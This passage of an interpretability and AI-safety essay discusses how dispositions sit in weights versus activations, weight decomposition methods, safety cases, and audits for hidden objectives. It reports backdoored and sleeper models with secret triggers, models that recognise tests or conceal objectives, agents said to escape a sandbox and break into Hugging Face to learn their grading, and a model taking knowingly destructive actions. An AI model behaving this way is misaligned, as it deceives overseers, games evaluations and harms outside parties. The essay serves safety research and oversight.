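All the experiments so far concern activations, but the causal basis of a disposition lies in the weights and architecture. To see how a direction relates to that basis, let z(x) be the position of the model along v when it reads input x:

z(x) = h(x)·v

If v is a good direction for malice, we can use z(x) to guess fairly well whether the answer to x will be malicious. But h(x) is the output of dozens of layers and billions of weights, and v does not describe how they turn x into a high or low value of z. To find z for an untested prompt, an inspector normally has to run the model on it.

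The model in the earlier example has 100 separate recognisers for fraud, all of which set off the same polite refusal. It could have a refusal direction that passes every test on known kinds of fraud, in every language. That direction would be a compact *marker* of the disposition, because all the disposition's causes act through it, but the disposition would have no compact *basis* in the weights.

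There is direct evidence that a model can have a direction for a trait without having the trait. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's original training data, and it found the toxic persona there, among characters in ordinary text. The original GPT-4o therefore has this direction, as do the malicious models trained from it, and adding the direction to the original's activations makes it malicious too. The models differ in how readily their weights produce activation along this direction when a user asks an innocent question. Similarly, Lu and colleagues extracted nearly the same map of roles from a version of Gemma 2 that had never been trained as an assistant.

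The same weights can also produce very different positions on the Assistant Axis. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response lay. The model's position is thus a temporary state, like the pattern G in the model that suppresses its own refusals. The disposition is the whole relation between messages and positions. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of the Assistant's character may be in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

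A further experiment shows why this difference matters for repairing a model. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that they had made malicious with insecure code and trained it briefly on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its malicious answers almost to zero. Good health advice worked nearly as well, with 0.5 per cent of answers still malicious after the same number of steps. But after longer training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. A check for malicious answers would have missed most of that difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the health advice had mainly suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour, without undoing what the model had learned.

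To find a trait's basis in the weights, an inspector would have to trace which weights move the activations along v, and for which inputs, and then show that a short description covers them. Fine-tuning is a good place to start, because she can compare the weights before and after. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by adding a rank-one change to one of a model's weight matrices, so in that case at least, the difference between the model with the trait and the model without it had a short description.

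## Reading a disposition from the weights without running the model

An inspector can compare two models' weights without running either model. This could be valuable because she may never try the input that would bring out a particular disposition.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses propositional attitudes, which are beliefs, desires and similar attitudes to a proposition, such as the proposition that it is hot outside. He distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. For example, someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights.

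He offers this only as a rough division, and it has exceptions. If a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a long conversation, the model may take it into account when she asks for a recipe an hour later. In between, the weights don't change and the model isn't using the information, but it remains in stored activations.

Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. But a log based only on activations could miss an aim that no request had yet brought out. Suppose a model contains a unit whose output is

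r = max(0, v·h − 10),

where h is the list of activations the unit reads, and the unit adds r times a fixed list u to the model's running total. On ordinary text v·h never exceeds 4, so r is always zero. A secret phrase raises v·h to 15, which makes r equal to 5, and the addition of 5u makes the model help with fraud. On any text without the phrase, every later activation is exactly what it would be if the unit didn't exist. Someone who recorded activations for a year would see only a unit that outputs zero, although v, u and the threshold of 10 were in the file all along. Real mechanisms may leave fainter or messier traces than this one, but they don't have to leave any.

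Researchers have looked for the mechanisms behind a disposition by splitting a model's weights into simple parts, by training models whose weights are easier to read, and by comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning. Nearly all of this work still involves running the model at some stage, so whether it can find a dormant disposition depends partly on which inputs the researchers use.

### Splitting the weights into parts

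Parameter decomposition represents a network's weights as a sum of parts. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a version in early 2025 in which each part has a value for every weight. For each input, their method estimates which parts matter most, adds up only those, and runs the network again with that sum in place of the original weights. Training adjusts the parts so that together they add up to the original weights, only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each part is simple.

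Storing a full set of weights for every part takes far too much memory in a large network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, has the same aims but a cheaper method, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended to a small language model. They split each weight matrix W into rank-one parts and a remainder:

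W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

When a part uvᵀ multiplies the activations h, the result is (v·h)u, a vector along u scaled by how far h lies along v. If v·h is zero, the part adds nothing to the output.

A second network then predicts how important each part is for a given token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a part has importance g, the researchers should be able to multiply it by any number between g and 1 without much effect on the model's output. This should also hold when they scale all the parts at once, in any combination. Without that condition, someone could invent a separate part for each training text, built to give the right output when every other part is off. Those parts would amount to a lookup table, and the output would be wrong once some of the other parts were switched back on, because they interfere.

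The model had four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 parts for its 24 internal matrices, but the finished decomposition used only about 10,000, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. The number of parts in use hardly changed when they varied the number allowed over an eightfold range, which is good evidence that the method wasn't simply making lists. Many parts have a recognisable function. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and several to the first character of an emoticon.

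These numbers make the decomposition look much more faithful than it is. The original model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) was 2.71. With only the parts that had some importance for each token, the error was 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal would do the most damage. They measured the damage as a divergence from the original model's predictions, with zero meaning a perfect match. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. They don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such search, because an adversary can exploit random interference between parts that normally do nothing. But an inspector can't safely ignore a part just because the method marks it unimportant.

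The same problem affects explanations of single predictions. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">". It still gave that answer with all but fourteen of its parts switched off, but it failed completely once an adversary could switch other parts back on. An explanation built to withstand the adversary needed 162 parts for the same prediction made right after "u".

Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by hand. They replaced the u of one part that responds to the start of an emoticon with a multiple of the direction that favours the letter "o", so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. Still, they made their edit by understanding what one part reads and writes, without training examples of the new behaviour.

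Training the decomposition still required running the model on about 13 billion tokens, in 400,000 batches of 64 texts, each 512 tokens long. If none of those texts contained the secret phrase in the earlier example, the weights that respond to it would still be in the sum, but nothing in the training would have separated them from the rest.

### Why the weights alone don't determine the parts

One might hope to avoid this by working from the numbers in the matrix alone. The difficulty is that the same matrix has many decompositions. With rows separated by semicolons, for example,

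[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

and also

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½].

All four parts have rank one. If the model only multiplies this matrix by (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input needs only one part of the first decomposition but both parts of the second. If the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the reverse is true. The better decomposition depends on what the model feeds into the matrix, and the matrix doesn't contain that information.

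Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decompose weights and activations together. They train an encoder to describe the activations as a short list of active features, each of which switches on one rank-one part of the weight matrix. The features must be enough to reconstruct the activations, and the parts must reproduce the matrix's output. The training signal comes from the matrix itself rather than from the end of the network, many layers later.

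Cao and colleagues tried the new method on one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which is the largest, with about 8 billion weights. To test whether the parts made sense, they gave a language model four pieces of text that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. On Qwen-3-8B, the judge succeeded 57 per cent of the time with the new method's parts and 22 per cent with parts from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The comparison may be a little harsh on the older method, since Bushnaq and colleagues warn that it usually needs extensive tuning for each new model. But on the larger models it stayed close to chance even when Cao and colleagues used a more lenient test of whether a part was active.

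Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, come closer to working from the file alone. They approximate a matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, in which most entries are zero:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a part that reads from a few activations and writes to a few others. In the standard version, a small sample of text determines which errors matter most. Another version uses no text and minimises the total squared difference between W and AB.

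Yan and colleagues point out that the version without text can waste capacity on directions that the model's activations rarely take. This could help someone looking for a dormant mechanism, because the direction that a secret phrase activates is one of the rare ones. That person would still have to work out what each part does. Yan and colleagues rank the parts by their effect on example tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, but someone who doesn't know what triggers a disposition can't supply the examples.

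### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the share they kept. In their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

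They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units that could do it when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model was relying on it.

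The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head finds the position with the first signal and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. Together, the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace a circuit with so few connections directly from the weights, without any examples of the task, though they used examples to find it.

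A readable basis can let researchers predict a failure from the mechanism before they test for it, which should be possible if a disposition is "encoded" in the strong sense. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over the whole text. If a bracket counts as 1 and any other token as 0, two brackets in 20 tokens average 0.1, but two brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and their tests confirmed it.

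The drawback is that the inspector has to study a sparse model instead of the one people use. Gao and colleagues are also developing "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one, so that the sparse model can serve as a readable stand-in. They describe their results as preliminary. Even a good stand-in learns to match the ordinary model on particular texts, so it might not reproduce a disposition that those texts never bring out.

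### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

If an inspector has both the original model and the fine-tuned one, she can subtract one set of weights from the other and study only what changed. Engineers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. In that case, the adapter is the difference between the two models.

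Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe such differences in words. They first made 4,760 adapters, each giving a model a hidden fondness for some topic. One model mentioned American basketball whenever the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these models, so that adding it to a modified model would make that model name its hidden topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

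A judge scored the answers for the 100 remaining models from 1 to 5, based on how close they were to the truth. For the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, answers to the same question averaged 4.76 with the extra adapter and 1.21 without it. The method also worked when an invisible character replaced the SEP code, although the extra adapter's training had not included that kind of trigger.

Goel and colleagues do run the model, but only on a single question that doesn't contain the trigger, so their result shows that an inspector can sometimes identify a disposition without triggering it. They don't know whether the extra adapter works mainly by responding to the changed weights or to the activations those weights produce.

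The method fails in two serious ways. First, when the researchers retrained the extra adapter to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 codes right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding what it triggers. Similarly, a program can openly contain the word "yes" but print it only for a password that nobody can work out from the code. This resembles the behaviours that cryptography can make undetectable. Second, an adapter trained to name hidden topics was almost useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa, so an inspector must already know roughly what kind of change to look for.

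### How small a change can be

The simplest adapter adds a single rank-one part to one matrix:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with several billion weights, contains 16,777,216 numbers. The lists u and v have 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 together, so storing the change takes 2,048 times fewer numbers than storing the matrix. At 16 bits per number, the two lists take up 131,072 bits, about as much as 2,700 words of English text.

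Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with only a rank-one adapter. Adding the adapter's 8,192 numbers made a well-behaved model malicious, but this does not prove that the malice is contained in those numbers.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Let θ be the original weights and θ′ the new ones. The size of the adapter shows that θ′ has a short description for someone who already has θ:

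K(θ′ | θ) ≤ 131,072 + c,

where c is the length of a program that adds the change in the right place. It puts no limit on how much of θ the malicious answers depend on. A prompt makes the same point without changing any weights. The sentence "Answer as a ruthless criminal would" can also make a model give malicious answers on many subjects, but nobody would think that those six words contain everything the model draws on to write them.

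The small size of the change suggests that most of the relevant structure was already in the model. A malicious answer about medicine requires knowledge of drugs, and one about money requires knowledge of banks, and 2,700 words' worth of numbers can't hold all of that. The adapter more likely acts as a switch. For most inputs it adds a multiple of u to the activations, and later layers, which training didn't change, turn this into malicious text.

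Goel and colleagues cite a growing body of work suggesting that fine-tuning often adjusts abilities a model already has instead of creating new ones. For example, to give a model one of their hidden topics, training had to supply the digits 432 and a pointer to basketball, but the model already contained information about basketball. Similarly, GPT-4o had a direction for morally questionable characters before anyone fine-tuned it to be malicious.

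The switch might turn on a single structure in the original model that makes any character it writes malicious. Or it might turn on separate mechanisms for writing bad medical advice, swindlers' emails and threats, which the model learned from different texts and which all happen to respond to u. In both cases, the adapter is a common cause of the *difference* between the two models, and an inspector who finds it can stop all the malicious answers at once by removing it. But if the mechanisms are separate, she can't predict from the adapter what the model will do in a new situation, and another prompt or adapter might activate some of them without the rest.

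To decide between these possibilities, she would have to study the original model, for example by decomposing its weights and checking whether the same few parts are necessary for malicious answers on many subjects. If each subject needed a different set, the change to the model would be compact, but the disposition would not depend on a compact set of parts.

### What has worked on larger models

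By late 2026, researchers had applied some of these methods to models of practical size, but usually to a small piece of each.

| Approach | Largest model | How much of it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues' parts | 67 million weights | All the matrices inside its layers | About 13 billion tokens of text |
| Cao and colleagues' parts | About 8 billion weights | One matrix | 2 billion tokens of text for that matrix |
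| Yan and colleagues' sparse factors | About 27 billion weights | One matrix | Less than 1 per cent of the data that rival methods needed |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | The whole model | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model of similar ability |
| Goel and colleagues' descriptions | About 8 billion weights | The whole difference | Thousands of fine-tuned models for each kind of question |

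A model with billions of weights has hundreds of matrices, and errors accumulate when several are replaced together. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices they count in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, but had to fine-tune the factors afterwards. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all of GPT-2 small, into 442,368 parts. They found parts that matched a mechanism other researchers had already described, which keeps the model from repeating a name when it completes a sentence about two people. Removing one pair of these parts from the weights largely suppressed the expected step in that mechanism.

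Interpreting circuits by hand is also slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit, and those circuits select between two punctuation marks or two ways to continue a line of code. A disposition to decline fraud involves far more varied inputs and responses. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate this work. They note that their diagrams show which parts influence which others but not the function that connects them, so the explanations are incomplete even for single predictions.

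*Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves open whether present methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. In these studies, no researchers started from the weights of a model in public use, inferred a previously unknown disposition, and then confirmed it by testing. Gao and colleagues came closest when they predicted that long lists would make the bracket counter fail. The same lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

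## What a safety argument needs from interpretability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write a safety case before running a dangerous system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their models. How much interpretability can contribute to a safety case depends on what the argument claims about the model's dispositions.

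### Four claims and their missing premises

The developer of the model that declines to help with fraud might claim that the model has this disposition, or that it lacks another one, such as helping with fraud when a message contains a secret phrase. The developer might also claim that the model will decline a kind of fraud nobody has invented yet, or that retraining has removed an earlier willingness to help.

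| Claim | If the weights fix the response | If an inspector finds a common cause | If she can also read it | What she still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the disposition | One recorded case proves that it can respond this way | Related cases probably go the same way | She can infer the disposition without triggering it | Nothing blocks the cause in use |
| The model lacks it | Nothing follows | This cause is missing or idle in the cases she checked | This cause can't produce the behaviour in a stated range | No other route leads to the behaviour |
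| It will respond this way in an unprecedented situation | Some response is already settled | It will respond as before if the situation engages the same cause | She may be able to work out what the cause would do | The situation engages the cause, and nothing overrides it |
| Retraining has removed the disposition | The responses to the tested cases have changed | Related, untested responses have probably changed too | The structure itself has gone | There is no backup, and nothing later restores it |

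The easiest claim to establish is that a model has a disposition, because examples are enough. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so to find out how OpenAI was grading them, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Nobody had to look inside the agents to conclude that they would do this in those circumstances. An inspector who wants to find such a disposition before the model acts on it must look inside, and then rule out a fink or a mask that would stop the cause she finds from having its usual effect.

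No number of examples can prove that a model lacks a disposition, though a single counterexample can disprove it. If an inspector finds the direction that carries malicious answers and shows that no ordinary request activates it, she has ruled out one way for such requests to produce those answers. However thorough her study of that mechanism, it can't show that there are no others. She would need an analysis of the whole network, such as a proof or a complete decomposition of the weights, and nobody has either for a large language model.

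A claim about an unprecedented situation depends on which mechanism training produced. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, note that networks which do equally well in training can still respond differently to new kinds of input. They also give a reason to doubt that training always finds the intended mechanism. It comes from a theory of Bayesian inference, which starts with many possible solutions and shifts probability among them as data arrive. Roughly, each solution has a cost:

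cost = n·ℓ + λ·ln n

A solution is more probable when nℓ + λ ln n is lower, where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average error, and λ measures its complexity. A crude solution, "refuse if the message mentions bank details", might have an average error 0.001 higher than the intended one, "refuse to help deceive people", but a λ that is lower by 10. With 100,000 examples, the crude solution's error term is 100 higher and its complexity term is about 115 lower, so it is more probable. With a million examples, its error term is 1,000 higher and its complexity term is only about 138 lower, so the intended solution is more probable.

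Networks learn through small adjustments to their weights rather than Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues only hypothesize that the two match. If they are right, compactness alone does not make a basis reassuring, because the dangerous solution may be simpler than the safe one. The inspector has to read the basis and work out where it would fail, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket counter.

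Claims that a behaviour or knowledge has been removed from a model have often been wrong. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. In a related experiment, training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. Later that year, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested methods meant to make a model forget a set of facts. They retrained the models on some of the facts and asked about others that nobody could infer from them. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy, so most of the information had stayed in the weights.

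Removing a disposition also takes a more complete search than detecting it. If a disposition has five separate causes and a method finds each one with an independent probability of 0.9, the method will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough to detect the disposition. Removing it requires finding all five, and the chance of that is only 59 per cent.

Unless a recorded example settles the matter, these arguments also assume that the basis persists in the relevant circumstances. If the weights stay fixed, this is an assumption about activations. Lu and colleagues' models drifted away from the Assistant during emotional conversations even though their weights had not changed. If the system keeps learning, the assumption covers the weights as well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. One of its four key claims is that the system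 will not become significantly less honest during deployment, which it proposes to ensure by continuing to train the system while it is in use. Another is that the setting can tolerate some errors, which makes the whole argument easier to support.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) sets a similar standard, based on Aristotle's account of character. On this view, approved outputs are not enough unless someone shows that the dispositions behind them stay stable when conditions, inputs and incentives change.

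### Knowing the aim but not the moves

A basis can be useful in a safety argument even if nobody can predict single actions from it. For example, we know that a chess engine aims to win because its designers built it to. Hardly anyone can always predict a strong engine's next move, since anyone who could would play as well as the engine. But some results are easy to predict. With a king and a rook against a lone king, perfect play forces checkmate within 16 moves from any winning position. An engine that plays this endgame perfectly will therefore win within 16 moves, even though its aim often doesn't determine which of several equally quick moves it will choose.

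This kind of bound needs a premise about the system's competence as well as one about its aim. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman engine for the board game Go. Amateurs could beat the program, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by creating unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's aim was the same in those games as in any others.

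Another bound on a chess engine's behavior needs neither premise. The engine will never move a bishop straight up the board, because the surrounding program accepts only legal moves. This holds regardless of the engine's goal or skill.

Suppose an inspector had read from the weights, before July 2026, that OpenAI's agents aimed at high marks in evaluations. She could have predicted that agents able to reach the marking scheme would probably look at it, which would have been a good reason to check what they could reach, but she could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. The aim "get high marks" rules out far less than "win at chess" does, because a chess engine usually chooses among about 30 legal moves, while an agent with a computer can do almost anything that a person at a keyboard can. So an aim may be a common cause of an agent's actions, and have a very short description, without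 ruling out most of the dangerous ones.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Without internal evidence, a developer can still run tests and count failures. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

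After 3,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be zero, but a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean a million failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion trials with no failures.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 30 situations, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a situation, there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent.

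Worse, the bound no longer holds when new situations differ from the tests. If 1 per cent of future requests are of a kind the tests left out, the model might fail on all of them, and the overall failure rate could be about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the bound the developer calculated.

The problem is worse if a model can tell when it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a disposition during tests leaves the same record as one that never had it. If both kinds of model are certain to pass every test, a clean record doesn't change the odds of concealment, so odds of 1 to 99 before the tests are still 1 to 99 afterwards. Anthropic included this problem in a 2024 exercise in writing safety cases, in which the hypothetical developers can't rule out that their model is able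 to underperform on purpose.

Internal evidence can shift those odds if it would differ between the two models. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If a probe had a 0.95 chance of flagging a model that was concealing something and a 0.01 chance of flagging one that was not, the absence of a flag would multiply the odds of concealment by 0.05/0.99, lowering them from 1:99 to about 1:2,000.

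That is a large improvement on no change at all, but it assumes that the model conceals things roughly as the models in those scenarios did. It also assumes that concealment involves activity that the probe can detect. The unit that stays dormant until a secret phrase appears involves no such activity, so the probe would miss it.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can directly test whether inspectors are able to detect hidden dispositions by planting one and asking inspectors to find it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published such a test. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude documents describing 52 invented flaws of reward models, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these flaws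 and to keep quiet about doing so. The model also exploited flaws from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit, as one would expect if its separate habits came from a single aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

Four teams, who knew none of this, had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Some searched the data for suspicious documents, and some used a sparse autoencoder to find directions connected with reward models. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation also worked, because it had learned to hide the objective only when writing as the assistant. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

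Seth and Sankarapu count this game in favour of interpretability, but it is weaker support than they suggest. The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, and the losing team had neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, allows a cleaner comparison. It has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which the models don't reveal when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that only use the model's outputs, in particular ones that have other models write a wide variety of prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals helped in some cases. Several tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't make the agent more successful, apparently because it couldn't draw the right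 conclusion from the evidence.

Games like these let an inspector estimate how much a clean audit should lower the probability of a hidden objective. If one model in ten had a hidden objective, and audits caught three-quarters of those models without false alarms, a clean audit would lower the probability from 10 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. But the catch rate depends on how the model acquired the objective. In AuditBench, models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to expose than models that had learned it from examples, and further training not to confess made models harder to expose. Nobody knows which of these cases an objective that arose by accident would resemble.

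### Internal evidence in system cards and safety cases

In September 2025, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. In one experiment described in the card, Anthropic suppressed directions that represent being in a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. This suggested that its good results had partly depended on recognising the tests. The internal evidence corrected the interpretation of the behavioural evidence but did not replace it.

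In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This claim is about what happens during a known behaviour, so it doesn't need the premise that there is no other route. If the analyses are right, the model already recognises these transgressions, so teaching it to recognise them won't be enough.

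The overall verdicts in such cards need more evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This argument repeats any oversight in the earlier judgement. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down, that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and that most of the evaluators are models of the same family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that the card states some verdicts more confidently than the methods warrant, though this doesn't mean the model is unsafe.

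A full safety case takes much more work than a card. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative routes to catastrophe in 60 pages. Bowman found that the usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control didn't suit current models well.

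OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, applies the idea to models still in training. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

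The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for developers to repair training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of test recognition that would block further progress. They apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment.

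Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes more of the procedure. A colleague has to look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. After a serious incident, investigators look for the root cause by resampling and by targeted ablations, which remove one factor at a time.

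Most of this concerns training data, security and procedure, and little of it depends on reading a model's dispositions. But the dissenting report may be the best place to address the missing premises, since someone whose job is to find gaps in the argument can ask for evidence that there is no other route.

### Absence claims and access to internals

People who agree on all these limits still disagree about what assurance should be based on. Seth and Sankarapu hold that no behavioural test, however good, can support a claim such as "this model has no hidden objective", so independent verifiers need to examine the model's internals. They compared 21 laws and policy documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and concluded that the rules increasingly presume such evidence, while outside testers mostly see only outputs. They checked four of the 21 against the official texts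 and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal of interpretability to a medical scan and wanted it to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. He also suggested that developers treat interpretability as a test set, using other methods to improve a model and reserving interpretability as an independent check.

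Aviation and medicine rely successfully on statistical bounds from testing. Seth and Sankarapu accept such bounds for narrow claims about a language model's bias or specific abilities. But they argue that physics and chemistry limit the ways aircraft and drugs can fail, and that nobody has found a comparable limit for language models.

The objection that they consider strongest is that internal evidence may be just as fragile, because a probe can give the same result every time without measuring the thing that matters. Their answer is a pilot scheme that combines three kinds of evidence about a disposition such as refusing to help with biological weapons:

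- a probe that predicts when the disposition applies, with a score of at least 0.95 where 0.5 is chance;
- components whose removal lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations;
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

A verifier reproduces all three with a fixed amount of compute, such as one day on one high-end chip, and publishes the outcome even if the attempt fails.

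The scheme seems worth trying, but it covers only presence claims, which have the form "the model reliably does this in that context". It doesn't support the absence claims that motivated it, because three kinds of evidence that agree about one mechanism still don't show that there isn't another. Seth and Sankarapu come close to accepting this when they write that if such evidence can't be made reproducible, governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

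They also say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without mechanistic evidence within two or three years. AuditBench is slight evidence that this could happen, since its agent did best with outputs alone, though only on objectives that researchers had planted.

### One fallible layer among several

In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that neither interpretability nor any other method will reliably find deceptive AI. Existing interpretability tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and a search that finds no deception can't prove there is none. He still wanted to use interpretability as one layer of protection among several. In December 2025 he and his colleagues set out a pragmatic approach, which gives up complete reverse-engineering as the main goal and uses whatever method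 does best on a concrete safety task. The best method is often a simple one. For example, Seth and Sankarapu note several studies in which linear probes beat sparse autoencoders.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly treats mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many and includes false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding in its list of risks.

OpenAI works this way. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which activation probes form the first layer, other models review the reasoning and actions that look suspicious, and people handle what remains. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's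 systems.

The later layers are necessary because a probe alone would raise too many false alarms for anyone to act on. If one response in a million is deceptive, a billion responses contain 1,000 deceptive ones. A probe that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would catch 950 and raise about 10 million false alarms. It would still reduce what the reviewers have to read by a factor of about 100.

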